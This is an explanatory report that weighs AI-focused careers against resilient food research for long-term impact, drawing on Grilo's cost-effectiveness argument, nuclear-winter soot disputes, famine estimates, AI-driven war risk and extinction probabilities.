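# AI careers or resilient food work: which does more for how transformative AI turns out after a global catastrophe

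## The claim that AI work beats resilient food work for the long term

A nuclear war, a very large volcanic eruption or an asteroid strike could throw enough material into the upper atmosphere to dim sunlight around the world for years. Falling temperatures would reduce harvests, and famine could kill people even on continents the initial disaster didn't hit. Researchers call this kind of sunlight-blocking catastrophe an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* (Pham, García Martínez and colleagues, 2022) warned that it could cause agriculture to collapse worldwide.

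Cities burning in a nuclear war would send up sooty smoke. Soot that reaches the stratosphere, the layer of air above the rain clouds, can stay there for years because no rain washes it out. Researchers measure this soot injection in teragrams (Tg), each a million tonnes, and have long disputed how many a real war would produce.

Resilient foods are foods that people could produce at scale with little or no sunlight or in a cold climate. Seaweed tolerates dim, cool water, and mushrooms live on dead plant matter. Factories can break wood down into sugar, and some bacteria turn natural gas into protein. Much of the research on these foods comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a small charity that David Denkenberger and Ray Taylor founded in 2017. It concentrates on events that would remove 5% or more of the world's calories. Its staff study how to make resilient foods,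 what they would cost and how to distribute them, and they help governments and companies prepare. So "food work" here mostly means research, pilot projects and planning, and only to a small extent growing the food in advance. *Resilient foods* explains that ALLFED used to say "alternative foods", a term that still appears in older papers. In late 2025, ALLFED reported that a cut by a key funder had forced it to halve its budget, and it described itself as the only organisation that works solely on catastrophic failures of the food system.

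Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some people fear that such systems will escape human control. Another fear is lock-in, in which some values or rulers become fixed for a very long time, possibly with the help of AI. Who builds transformative AI and what they want from it matter a great deal for lock-in, and a famine that kills hundreds of millions of people might change both.

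AI work and resilient food work have no obvious common measure, so this section compares them by their effect on the far future, which longtermists (people who give great weight to future generations) treat as the main test of an action. They reason that if humanity survives, most of the people who will ever live have not been born yet, so a small change in the odds of a good long future can outweigh a large benefit today. Many people reject this reasoning and would instead compare lives saved in the coming decades, which may well lead to a different answer.

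### Grilo's argument

The claim that AI work does more than resilient food work for the long-term future comes from Vasco Grilo (2023), in *Famine deaths due to the climatic effects of nuclear war*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with their money and careers. Most of the post is an estimate of how many people would starve. Grilo guesses that planning, research and development for resilient foods saves lives in the near term about as well as the top charities of GiveWell, an evaluator that looks for cheap ways to save lives, though he says this guess could easily change. He thinks the work falls short as a way of improving the long-run future.

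Grilo accepts that a nuclear war could matter for the very long term. He quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who thinks the biggest effect may come through the values of the civilisation that recovers, particularly through whether democracies or dictatorships develop advanced AI. But if the aim is therefore to improve how transformative AI turns out, Grilo argues, you should expect to do better by working on transformative AI. He names technical AI safety research, AI governance and coordination, information security, AI hardware, work on China, and a better understanding of India and Russia. He thinks it would be "a surprising and suspicious convergence" if a broad effort against starvation were also among the best ways to achieve that aim.

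He also expects the lead of AI work to grow as the expected time until transformative AI shrinks. He anticipates the reply that resilience to catastrophes deserves money even if prevention is hard. Where that is true, he says, the resilience work should be about AI and politics, and people could study how a nuclear war or a pandemic would affect democracy and AI development afterwards. He doubts that famine relief becomes far more valuable in a very bad catastrophe. Even after half the population had died, he thinks, preventing a death from starvation would not be so different from saving a life now. He would like a more specific account of how less starvation, at the margin, leads to better AI.

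Cost-effectiveness "at the margin" is the good that the next dollar or worker does, as opposed to the average so far. When Grilo calls food work "not cost-effective" for the long term, he mostly means that it is less cost-effective than the next grants of the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI risk and pandemics, not that it should get nothing.

He labels all of this an a priori view, writing that he *feels* there are better ways to shape transformative AI. He makes many calculations about warheads and soot in the post, but doesn't estimate how much a year of AI safety research or governance work achieves. Without that estimate, the ranking is an informed prior.

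Grilo had ties to both sides of the comparison, though these don't show whether he is right. He was a contractor for ALLFED when he wrote the post, and he stated that the views were his alone. By playing down ALLFED's work, he was at least not promoting his own job. But he also mentions that his donations go to the Long-Term Future Fund, so he had a commitment on the AI side before he made the comparison.

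### What people in the four AI fields do

AI safety technical researchers look for ways to stop AI systems from behaving dangerously. The *AI safety technical research career review* by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact, describes empirical research in which teams work directly with machine-learning models to identify risks and develop ways to reduce them. According to the review, many team members are software engineers.

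People in AI governance work on laws, safety standards, internal company policies and international agreements about AI. Some work in government, others in think tanks or AI companies.

Information security specialists keep intruders out of computers at AI companies and other sensitive places. They protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, among other things. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so a theft can give a rival or a hostile state the results of years of work.

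In *AI hardware*, 80,000 Hours expects particularly high demand in AI risk policy and research for experts on the specialised chips that run AI systems, since officials who want to regulate chips need someone who knows what the chips can do. It also warns that becoming such an expert is hard and will suit few people.

Grilo's list matches the AI career paths that 80,000 Hours recommends almost item for item, including the separate entry for China. People recommend those paths to reduce the risks of AI in the world as it is now, and Grilo did not draw up the list with nuclear winter in mind.

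### Suspicious convergence

The warning about convergence goes back to Gregory Lewis's *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, which opens with an imaginary conversation. Oliver has concluded that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver concludes that donating to the opera is best for that too. Lewis explains why Eleanor has good reason to be suspicious.

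A large number of options can be scored on two goals and the scores plotted against each other. If the goals are unrelated, the points form a shapeless cloud, and the best option for one goal is no more likely than any other to be best for the second. If the goals match perfectly, the points lie on a line and the same option is best for both. Lewis thinks most real cases fall in between. He calls this weak convergence, meaning that options that do well on one goal tend to do fairly well on the other, so the points form an ellipse.

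When options' scores on two goals form an ellipse on a scatter plot, the top scorer on one goal is usually a good option for the other but rarely the best. This is partly because many options are only slightly worse on the first goal, and one of them will probably, by chance, do very well on whatever else the second goal depends on. It is also partly because the two goals can conflict at the extreme. People who run well also tend to throw well in the general population, but elite runners and elite throwers train differently, which weakens the link between the two abilities. Suppose a hundred options have bell-curve scores, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two goals. The top scorer on the first goal will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on that goal. Its expected score on the second goal is half of that, 1.25 standard deviations above average, and about ten other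 options would score higher.

Lewis argues that when someone already committed to the opera reports that it also wins on a new criterion, motivated reasoning is often a more likely explanation than a lucky coincidence. One symptom he looks for is people changing their beliefs but not their choices, as when someone becomes convinced that the far future matters enormously and then finds new reasons for the career or charity they had already chosen. He adds that Oliver may be right even if he is biased, and that Eleanor should usually keep listening to his arguments.

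People developed the idea of resilient foods to keep survivors alive after a catastrophe, and food work may be an excellent way to do that. We should expect it to be a decent way to make transformative AI go well too, but we should be surprised if it is the best way, because options chosen specifically for that goal are more likely to serve it well.

I (think) the presumption is real but weaker than it first looks.

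Lewis's argument is about the single best option in a large field, and he says himself that the same option coming out best on two different measures is less surprising when the field is smaller. Someone who defends food work on longtermist grounds does not need it to be the best option in the world for AI. They only need the next dollar spent on food to do more than the next dollar spent on AI safety, and it is much easier for food work to beat one alternative than all of them.

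The amount of money already in each field also matters. When few people have worked on a problem, the first projects can be unusually productive, which can make up for a less direct route to the goal. In the comments on the post, Denkenberger conceded to Grilo that the causal chain from food to better AI is longer, but argued that resilient foods are orders of magnitude more neglected. Grilo answered that projects to keep democracy going through a catastrophe would also be very neglected, and would aim at the political outcome directly. That is a fair answer, but it favours a kind of work that hardly exists yet and doesn't strengthen the case for the four established AI fields.

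Those fields also face a convergence problem. People chose them to reduce AI risk in an undamaged world. The claim that the same four careers are also the best for improving how AI turns out after a nuclear war is the sort that Lewis taught us to distrust. The war may have destroyed the laboratory whose security someone improved, or brought down the government that adopted a careful AI law.

In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) ranked the two in the opposite order to Grilo. Their models gave at least 84% confidence that investing in resilient foods does more for the long term than investing in AI safety. They added that their overall confidence is significantly lower because civilisation's long-run path is hard to predict.

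### The comparison as a formula

A simple formula shows where the two sides part. It is this report's own and does not come from Grilo or Denkenberger. Future value is the expected worth of everything that may happen from now on, set at 100% for a world without the catastrophe. The formula needs five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that a sunlight-blocking catastrophe comes before transformative AI.
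- *D* is the share of future value that the catastrophe destroys.
- *f* is the share of *D* that one unit of food work averts.
- *a* is the gain in future value from one unit of AI work if no catastrophe comes.
- *s* is the surviving share, the fraction of *a* that remains if the catastrophe does come.

A unit can be a million dollars or a year of someone's career, so long as it is the same on both sides.

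Food work pays off only if the catastrophe happens. That has probability *p*, and the work then saves a fraction *f* of the loss *D*:

**Food work = *pDf***

AI work pays off either way. With probability 1 − *p* there is no catastrophe and it yields the full *a*. With probability *p* there is one, and only *sa* is left:

**AI work = (1 − *p*)*a* + *psa***

The formula omits catastrophes that come after transformative AI and the benefits of food work in other food crises, such as crop failures on several continents at once. It also uses a single average catastrophe, although food work may avert a larger share of the damage in mild catastrophes than in severe ones. Strictly, *Df* should be the average of the product of *D* and *f* across catastrophes. The value of *f* could also be negative. Grilo estimates about a one-in-three chance that even fully preventing the famine worldwide would have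 a harmful long-run effect, on assumptions he calls quite speculative.

Much of the disagreement between Grilo and Denkenberger is about *D*. Grilo's model gives a chance of about three in a million that the climatic effects of nuclear war will kill half the world's population before 2050, though he says the real figure must be higher because the model may be wrong. Denkenberger objected in the comments that the model leaves out cascading effects, in which trade breaks down, civilisation may collapse, and even if it does not, AI may end up with worse values. He thought this was probably their largest disagreement. If he is right, food work does much more for the long-term future per life saved than Grilo estimates.

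The formula also separates two questions that are easy to run together. One is which kind of work does more *given* a catastrophe. There *p* drops out, and AI work wins if

***sa* > *Df***

The other is which does more *overall*, when nobody knows whether the catastrophe will come. AI work wins that one if

**(1 − *p*)*a* + *psa* > *pDf***

Divide both sides by *p* and rearrange, and food work wins overall only if

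***Df* > *sa* + *a*(1 − *p*)/*p***

So food work is the better choice overall only if it beats AI work in the damaged world by more than *a*(1 − *p*)/*p*, which makes up for the futures in which the catastrophe never comes and the food plans go unused. The smaller *p* is, the larger that margin becomes. As long as *a* is positive, AI work that wins given a catastrophe also wins overall. But AI work can be the better choice today even if it would be nearly useless after a nuclear war.

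Grilo's point about timelines bears on the overall question. If transformative AI comes sooner, there is less time for a catastrophe to come first, so *p* falls and food work has to do more to beat AI work. The comparison between *sa* and *Df* changes only if the timeline also affects those quantities, which it might. Zershaaneh Qureshi, writing for 80,000 Hours in 2026, concluded that the remaining hours of a career matter more than ever because AI is advancing so rapidly, which suggests a high *a* for people who can contribute now. For someone who would first need several years of training in chip design, a short timeline could bring *a* close to zero.

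## How likely a sunlight-blocking famine is before transformative AI arrives

The value of *p* depends on how likely a sunlight-blocking catastrophe is in any one year and on how many years remain before transformative AI. Nuclear war accounts for most of the yearly risk. Scientists broadly agree on how a nuclear war could cause a famine, but they have argued since the 1980s about how much soot burning cities would send into the stratosphere.

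### How a nuclear war could cause a famine

A nuclear explosion over a city gives off a flash of heat that can light fires kilometres away. The blast wave then blows out some of the flames, but it also wrecks buildings and starts new fires. Where there is enough to burn, the fires can merge into a firestorm, in which one column of hot air rises over the city and pulls in wind from all sides. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an evidence review requested by Congress, describes what could happen next.

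The height the soot reaches matters a great deal, because rain usually clears smoke from below the stratosphere within about a week. Soot can also climb after the fire is out, because it absorbs sunlight and heats the surrounding air, which then rises. The National Academies committee cites the Australian wildfires of 2019–20, whose smoke rose from 14 to 30 km between January and March 2020.

Enough soot in the atmosphere cools the land quickly and reduces rainfall. Crops ripen late or die of cold. Governments that fear shortages at home then stop exporting food, so countries that rely on imports can run short even if their own harvests hold up.

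Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated how many calories each country would have after each of six possible nuclear wars, once it had eaten its stored food. They ran a climate model for each war and fed the results into models of ocean fisheries and of maize, wheat, rice and soybean crops. Five of the wars are between India and Pakistan. In the sixth, the United States and its allies fight Russia.

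| Soot in the stratosphere (Tg) | Weapons on cities and industry | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | People without food at the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
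| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last column shows how many people would starve if each country fed as many of its people as it could at 1,911 kilocalories a day and gave the rest nothing. In this scenario, countries stop trading food, and half of the grain they now feed to animals goes to people. The study's total population was 6.7 billion, the figure for 2010.

Even in the smallest war, the four crops yield 7% fewer calories over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. The loss reaches 50% with 47 Tg of soot, and about 90% in the third and fourth years with 150 Tg. Wild sea fish can't fill the gap because they supply only about 0.5% of the world's calories. The damage is worst in the north. With 27 Tg from a war between India and Pakistan, food production falls by less than 10% in those two countries, but by between 30% and 86% in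 China, Russia, the United States, France, North Korea and the United Kingdom.

The numbers in the table depend heavily on the assumption about trade. Xia and colleagues also calculated that if people shared food equally around the world, wasted none and ate all the crops that now go to livestock, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 Tg. So in the five smaller wars people would starve because food did not reach them, and only in the largest would the world have too little food. Xia and colleagues also left out hardier crop varieties and resilient foods, which would lower the toll. But they assumed that farmers would still have fuel, fertiliser and working roads. New Zealand could probably grow enough food for itself in a nuclear winter, but it imports all its refined fuel, and its tractors and trucks would stop without it.

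### How much soot would reach the stratosphere

Xia and colleagues took their soot amounts from earlier work by Brian Toon of the University of Colorado, Alan Robock of Rutgers University and others. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, think a war like the smallest one in the table would put far less soot into the stratosphere and would be highly unlikely to cause significant global cooling.

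Toon's group multiplies the area that would burn by the fuel on it and by the soot each kilogram of fuel gives off. For a war with 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each, this comes to 180 Tg of soot. They then assume rain removes 20% of the soot as it rises, and their climate model removes another 10 to 15% in the first days, which leaves about 70%.

Grilo tried to find the source of the 20% figure. He followed the citations from a 2019 paper to one from 2007 and then to one from 1990, and found the figure in each but no data that clearly supported it. Toon told him it came from comparing smoke with carbon monoxide in wildfire plumes. When Grilo tried the comparison himself, he got 44%, but Toon stood by 20%.

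Reisner and colleagues instead simulated the fire itself. They modelled the first 40 minutes of a city fire started by a 15-kiloton explosion, then fed the smoke into a climate model. After 40 minutes, only about 6% of the soot was above 12 km, and the rest was low enough that rain could wash it out.

Robock and colleagues objected in 2019 that real firestorms, such as those in Hamburg and Hiroshima, burned for hours, and that the simulated city held too little fuel. Reisner's team responded with two runs that used much more fuel, one of them well within the range where firestorms form, and the share of soot that rose above 12 km hardly changed. They also argued that light materials burn in the first half hour and that burning them lifts most of the soot. Grilo was not fully convinced, because the fire in the original simulation had made about 32% more soot by minute 40 than by minute 20,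 so it was still producing a good deal when the run ended.

The other objection was that Reisner's team had simulated dry air, and on this point later research supports Toon's side. When damp air rises and cools, its water vapour condenses and releases heat, which pushes the plume higher. Tarshish and Romps found in 2022 that dry firestorm plumes have at most half the warmth they need to reach the stratosphere, while moist plumes do reach it. The National Academies committee cites three modelling studies, one of them by Tarshish and Romps, in which moisture raised plumes by several kilometres. But condensing water also makes rain, and Tarshish and Romps did not model how much soot the rain would wash out. So we have good reason to think that plumes in moist air rise higher than Reisner's did, but we know much less about how much soot would remain in them.

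To compare the two sides, Grilo converted their results into the soot that reaches the stratosphere per kiloton detonated on cities, adjusting both to the same amount of fuel per unit area. Toon's results give 0.00215 Tg per kiloton, about 68 times the 0.0000315 Tg from Reisner's.

Most of this difference comes from how much soot the fires produce, not how high it rises. In Grilo's reconstruction, 70% of the soot reaches the stratosphere on Toon's view and 21% on Reisner's, counting soot that rises after the first 40 minutes. That explains a factor of 3.3, and soot production explains the remaining factor of about 20. Even if moist air carried all the soot into the stratosphere, Reisner's value would rise less than fivefold.

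The factor of 20 also rests on a rough correction. Reisner's team wrote that their model makes 10 to 100 times too much soot from a given amount of fuel, and Grilo divided their figure by 47 to allow for this. The two views would differ by a factor of about 15 if he had divided by 10, and about 145 if he had divided by 100. Better measurements of how much soot burning buildings give off would therefore narrow the range more than another study of plume height. The National Academies committee calls these emission factors highly uncertain and says researchers know less about the fuel in cities than in forests. The fires of the 1940s are poor guides because cities are now made of different materials and because the fires themselves varied widely. The fire in Nagasaki covered only about a quarter as much area as the one in Hiroshima.

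Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, thinks institutional interests help explain why scientists disagree about how severe the cooling would be. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found severe cooling. Scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it, and those laboratories benefit from a military strategy that severe cooling would call into question. Ross sides with the university scientists, though he accepts that their critics raise real uncertainties. His history is a reason for independent teams to repeat the Los Alamos simulations, but we can't learn from it how much soot a burning city would produce.

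The National Academies committee did not settle the disagreement either. It ran no models and did not estimate any particular war's effect on the climate. It found that scientists can simulate the climate's response fairly well once they know how much soot is in the atmosphere, but that they understand wars, city fires, ecosystems and societies much less well. It also proposed four wars for future studies to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and assumed that countries would use about half of their arsenals. These wars are far smaller than those researchers studied in the 1980s. A United Nations scientific panel is expected to report on the same questions in 2027.

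### Grilo's estimate of famine deaths

Grilo starts from a forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. In August 2023, the forecast gave a 32% chance that someone would detonate a nuclear weapon in war before 2050. Countries have used nuclear weapons in one year out of 79, and that rate of 1.27% a year suggests a similar chance, 28%, over the 26 years from 2024 to 2050.

A nuclear war would probably stay small. Metaculus users gave a 39% chance of at least 100 detonations if there is one, and an 11% chance of at least 1,000. Grilo fitted a curve to these two forecasts to estimate the chance of a large war, which he defines as at least 1,070 detonations because he thinks the cooling would begin to cause famine deaths at that point. The curve gives a 10.3% chance of a large war once the first weapon has gone off. Multiplying this by the 32% chance of at least one detonation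 before 2050 gives a 3.3% chance of a large nuclear war before then.

His average large war has 2,090 detonations, close to the National Academies committee's biggest scenario. He assumes 21.5% of the weapons hit cities, a figure also from Metaculus, with an average yield of 189 kilotons. For soot per kiloton, he uses the geometric mean of the two views (the square root of their product), which is 0.00026 Tg. These inputs imply that the war puts 22.1 Tg of soot into the stratosphere.

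For that much soot, the results of Xia and colleagues imply that about 1.2 billion people would go without food. Grilo estimates 392 million deaths, or 4.43% of a world population of 8.86 billion. His figure is lower because he assumes that international food trade continues, people eat all the grain now fed to livestock, and households waste no food. He doesn't expect all of this to happen. He hopes these optimistic assumptions make up for factors that Xia and colleagues left out, such as food aid and better farming methods, but he isn't so confident that they do.

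He also counts only deaths that follow from the cooling, which leaves out people who starve because the war destroyed ports, refineries or power grids. Matt Boyd, who studies how islands could survive such catastrophes, commented that trade disruption alone could cause famines, since nearly two-thirds of countries are net food importers and almost none make their own liquid fuel. The omission is serious for this comparison because deaths from lost trade matter as much as deaths from failed crops, and food planning might help prevent both.

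Multiplying the 392 million deaths in a large war by the 3.3% chance of one gives 12.9 million expected deaths before 2050, or about 496,000 a year. Grilo's range for deaths in a large war runs from 2 million at the 5th percentile to 1.45 billion at the 95th. His central estimate would be about 47 million (0.12 times as large) if he trusted only Reisner's view, and about 3.2 billion (8.3 times as large) if he trusted only Toon's.

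Using the geometric mean lowers the result a good deal. Someone who gives each view a 50% chance of being right should expect the average of 0.12 and 8.3, which is 4.2 times Grilo's figure, or about 1.6 billion deaths in a large war. Grilo replied to this kind of objection by saying that averages of such wide distributions depend too much on extreme values that may be nonsense. But his later post, *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, uses a full distribution with an average of 0.00242 Tg per kiloton, slightly above even his Toon value.

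Grilo's Toon value may also be too high for large wars. In the scenarios of Xia and colleagues, soot per kiloton falls about tenfold from the smallest war to the largest, because a few weapons can all hit dense city centres but thousands must also hit places with less to burn. Grilo uses one value for every war, and bases it on dense targets because forecasters thought that Indian cities were especially likely to be hit. With the Toon value, his large war, which has about 450 strikes on cities, would produce 183 Tg of soot. That is more than Xia and colleagues assume for 4,400 strikes with about five times the total yield. So the true multiplier for someone who trusts Toon is probably well below 8.3.

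### From a yearly risk to *p*

Spread evenly over 26 years, a 3.3% risk is about 0.13% a year. If transformative AI is *T* years away, then

***p* = 1 − (1 − 0.0013)^*T***

which is roughly 0.13% times *T* as long as the result is small. That makes *p* about 0.4% for three years, 0.8% for six and 3% for twenty-four.

More recent forecasts hardly change this. Grilo reports in *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* that the Metaculus probability of a detonation before 2050 had fallen from 32% to 29% by January 2024, which would lower his 3.3% estimate to 3.0%. Other published estimates for some kind of nuclear war are mostly between 0.25% and 2.5% a year. Multiplying these by Grilo's 10.3% chance of escalation gives 0.03% to 0.26% a year for a large nuclear war.

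The soot dispute matters more, because it changes which wars count as a sunlight-blocking catastrophe. In Grilo's model, nobody dies from the cooling until a war puts 11.3 Tg of soot into the stratosphere. That takes 1,070 detonations on his blended estimate of soot per detonation. He doesn't calculate the number for each view separately, but it can be worked out from his inputs. On Toon's estimate, about 130 detonations would be enough, and Grilo's curve gives about a 12% chance of a war that large before 2050. On Reisner's, it would take about 8,800, nearly every warhead that Grilo expects to exist, so the chance is close to zero. If the same share of weapons hit cities, three of the four wars that the National Academies committee proposed would pass the threshold on Toon's estimate, one on the blended estimate and none on Reisner's.

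Grilo's later post also estimates the chance of a worse outcome, a year in which the world could not feed everyone even if people shared all food equally. He estimates that this would take at least 84 Tg of soot and has a 4.22% chance of happening once a single nuclear weapon detonates, which comes to about 0.055% a year.

| What counts as the catastrophe | Chance per year | *p* at 3 years | *p* at 6 years | *p* at 24 years |
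|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling causes famine deaths, Reisner's soot value | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Cooling causes famine deaths, Grilo's blended value | 0.13% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Cooling causes famine deaths, Toon's soot value | 0.47% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 11% |
| Too little food in the world even if shared equally | 0.055% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

Someone who gives Reisner and Toon equal credence would again average the two and get about 0.7%, 1.4% and 5%, nearly twice the values from Grilo's blend. This higher *p* doesn't make food work twice as valuable, though, because it comes with a lower average *D*. Many of the extra wars only just pass the threshold and would do much less damage than a war with thousands of detonations.

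Volcanoes add little to the risk of a sunlight-blocking famine. Eruptions the size of Tambora's in 1815 happen roughly once or twice in a thousand years, so they are about as likely in a given year as Grilo's large nuclear war. Tambora caused crop failures and famine as far away as New England and Europe, but it cooled the world less than even the smallest war that Xia and colleagues modelled. Eruptions large enough to match a major nuclear winter are much rarer, perhaps one in ten or twenty thousand years, and asteroid impacts that could do so are rarer still. Including those eruptions would raise the yearly risk in Grilo's blended estimate by less than a tenth.

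The number of years until transformative AI arrives is at least as uncertain as the soot. Forecasters usually predict when AI will pass particular tests, not when it will be transformative, and the dates vary with the tests. In July 2026 the Metaculus forecast for "weakly general AI" was August 2028. To qualify, a single system must pass a conversation test and a school mathematics exam, among other things, which could happen with little change to the world. The forecast was October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which must also be able to assemble a complicated model car.

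The Forecasting Research Institute published much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, and its median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of past predictions) in 2047. But its demanding definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The dates also assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave an 80% chance. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress.

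Transformative AI could plausibly come before the last of these milestones or some years after the first, so it is reasonable to assume anywhere from three to twenty-four years until it arrives. Under Grilo's blended risk, *p* is eight times as high for twenty-four years as for three.

The formula should use the average waiting time rather than the median, however, because *p* grows almost in proportion to *T* and a small chance of a very long wait raises the average a lot. If you think there is a 50% chance that transformative AI comes in three years, a 30% chance that it takes ten and a 20% chance that it takes forty, your median is three years but your average is twelve and a half. That makes *p* about 1.6% instead of 0.4%. People who say that AI is "probably three years away" often have a distribution like this in mind, and they will underestimate *p* if they use three years as *T*.

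All these values of *p* are small, so the margin by which food work has to beat AI work in the damaged world, *a*(1 − *p*)/*p*, is large. With Grilo's blended risk, it is about 260*a* if transformative AI is three years away, 130*a* if it is six years away and 32*a* if it is twenty-four years away. With Toon's soot value and a twenty-four-year wait, it is only about 8*a*.

### AI rivalry as a cause of war

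The calculations so far use the same risk for every year, but there are reasons to expect the risk to rise. China had about 500 warheads in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2020, and US defence analysts think it could have 1,500 by 2035. More weapons make a large war easier to fight, and the tensions that lead countries to build them also make war more likely.

AI itself could be a bigger influence. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that the risk of nuclear war will increase during an AI takeoff, a period when AI automates scientific research and technology advances much faster than before. He builds on the political scientist James Fearon, who asked why rational states ever fight when war is wasteful and some bargain should leave both sides better off.

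One of Fearon's answers is that states can't always make promises that others believe. Suppose one country is about to build AI that would let it dominate everyone else. Its rivals might accept a promise not to do so, but once it has the power, nobody can punish it for breaking its word. A rival that foresees this may prefer to attack while it still can. Cotton-Barratt adds that the leading country might also strike first, to stop others from developing dangerous technology. The same logic applies if AI helps a country find and destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once, because deterrence relies on the victim being able to strike back. States might go to war shortly before such a technology exists, to avoid being vulnerable to it later.

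Another of Fearon's answers is secrecy. Each side knows more about its own strength than its opponent does and has reason to exaggerate or hide it. Cotton-Barratt thinks faster research will make such secrets more common and more valuable. A government might start a war because it wrongly believes a rival's laboratory is about to pull ahead for good. He also expects leaders under stress to make more mistakes when nobody understands what the newest systems mean for military power.

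He doesn't estimate how much the risk would rise, but he says that, knowing nothing else, one might think a tenfold increase as likely as a tenfold decrease. The expected risk would then be about five times the historical rate, because the average of 10 and 0.1 is about 5. Uncertainty about AI's effect therefore raises the expected risk, even for someone who has no idea whether AI will increase or decrease it.

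I think the argument about promises is a good reason to expect a takeoff to be more dangerous than an ordinary decade, but nobody knows how much more. AI might also lower the risk, for instance if states trusted AI systems to inspect each other's weapons or enforce a treaty. Cotton-Barratt hopes for such tools but expects the danger to grow before they are good enough for governments to rely on.

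If he is right, short timelines reduce *p* much less than Grilo supposes, because the dangerous years precede transformative AI whenever it arrives, and a shorter wait removes only the less dangerous ones. Suppose that the last three years before transformative AI are five times as dangerous as normal years, and that all the others carry Grilo's blended risk. Then *p* is about 1.9% instead of 0.4% if transformative AI is three years away, and about 4.5% instead of 3% if it is twenty-four years away. The longer wait makes the catastrophe a little over twice as likely, rather than eight times as likely.

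At three years, this shrinks the margin food work has to overcome from about 260*a* to about 50*a*. It also gives people in AI governance a way to affect *p*, which the formula treats as fixed. Cotton-Barratt mainly suggests helping leaders understand the strategic situation and negotiating early agreements to share the power that AI brings, so that no nuclear-armed state comes to see war as its best option. Any reduction in risk from this work would be a benefit of AI work that *a* and *s* leave out.

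## How a catastrophe could change who builds transformative AI, and with what values

A sunlight-blocking catastrophe could kill everyone, or leave survivors who never rebuild an advanced civilisation. Survivors could also keep or regain their technology and then build transformative AI under worse rulers, with worse values or with less care than people would have taken otherwise. The share of future value lost, *D*, combines all of these:

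***D* = 1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *n*)(1 − *v*)**

*e* is the chance that the catastrophe leads to human extinction, *n* is the chance that survivors never regain advanced technology, and *v* is the average share of future value lost in the worlds where advanced technology survives or returns. When all three are small, *D* is roughly their sum. Only *v* can be negative. If a nuclear war frightened people into building AI more carefully, it could improve the long-run outcome in this one respect.

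Many longtermists have focused on extinction and other total losses, which leaves out most of *v*. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond existential risk* that this focus assumes nearly every future is either close to the best possible or close to worthless. They think values, institutions and the distribution of power can also become locked in, so people can change the long-term future a great deal without changing the chance of extinction.

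### Extinction

In research for the Forethought Foundation, Luisa Rodriguez judged how likely each of three catastrophes would be to cause human extinction within about a generation.

| Share of people dead | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None (for example, a pandemic) | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
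| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, a worse winter and biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

The 90% case is already worse than the largest war that Xia and colleagues modelled, in which direct deaths and people without food add up to about 84% of the population.

Rodriguez expects survivors to live at first on leftover stocks, which would give them time to learn how to fish and farm. After a nuclear war, they would need cold-weather methods for at most a decade before returning to traditional farming. Between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers today, so many survivors would already have the skills. She also describes counterexamples, such as the Franklin expedition, whose more than 100 men slowly died in the Arctic because they did not know how to hunt there, while the local Inuit lived well. Such cases are a reason to expect many more deaths after a collapse,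 but humanity would go extinct only if every group of survivors failed.

To illustrate how demanding that requirement is, Rodriguez imagines 8 million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000. If each group has a 99% chance of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 the chance rises to 45%, but she doubts that a group that large would have a 99% chance of dying out. The independence assumption is weak, because a nuclear winter would strike every group in the same years. Rodriguez accepts that this would raise the risk, but argues that no catastrophe does equal damage everywhere, and that a winter that ended farming in the Northern Hemisphere might spare parts of the Southern. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between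 80,000 and 8,000.

Grilo reaches a far lower number in *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, where he puts the risk of extinction from nuclear war at 5.93 in a trillion per year. He takes the geometric mean of two estimates. For the first, he fitted 111 statistical models to deaths in past wars and asked how often a war would kill everyone, which gave about 6 in 100 trillion. For the second, he multiplied three probabilities:

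**1.31% × 4.22% × 0.0001% = 5.53 in 10 billion**

The 1.31% is the yearly chance of a nuclear detonation in war, and the 4.22% is the chance that the world then has too little food for everyone. The third number, one in a million, is the chance that such a shortage leads to extinction. Grilo bases it on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years.

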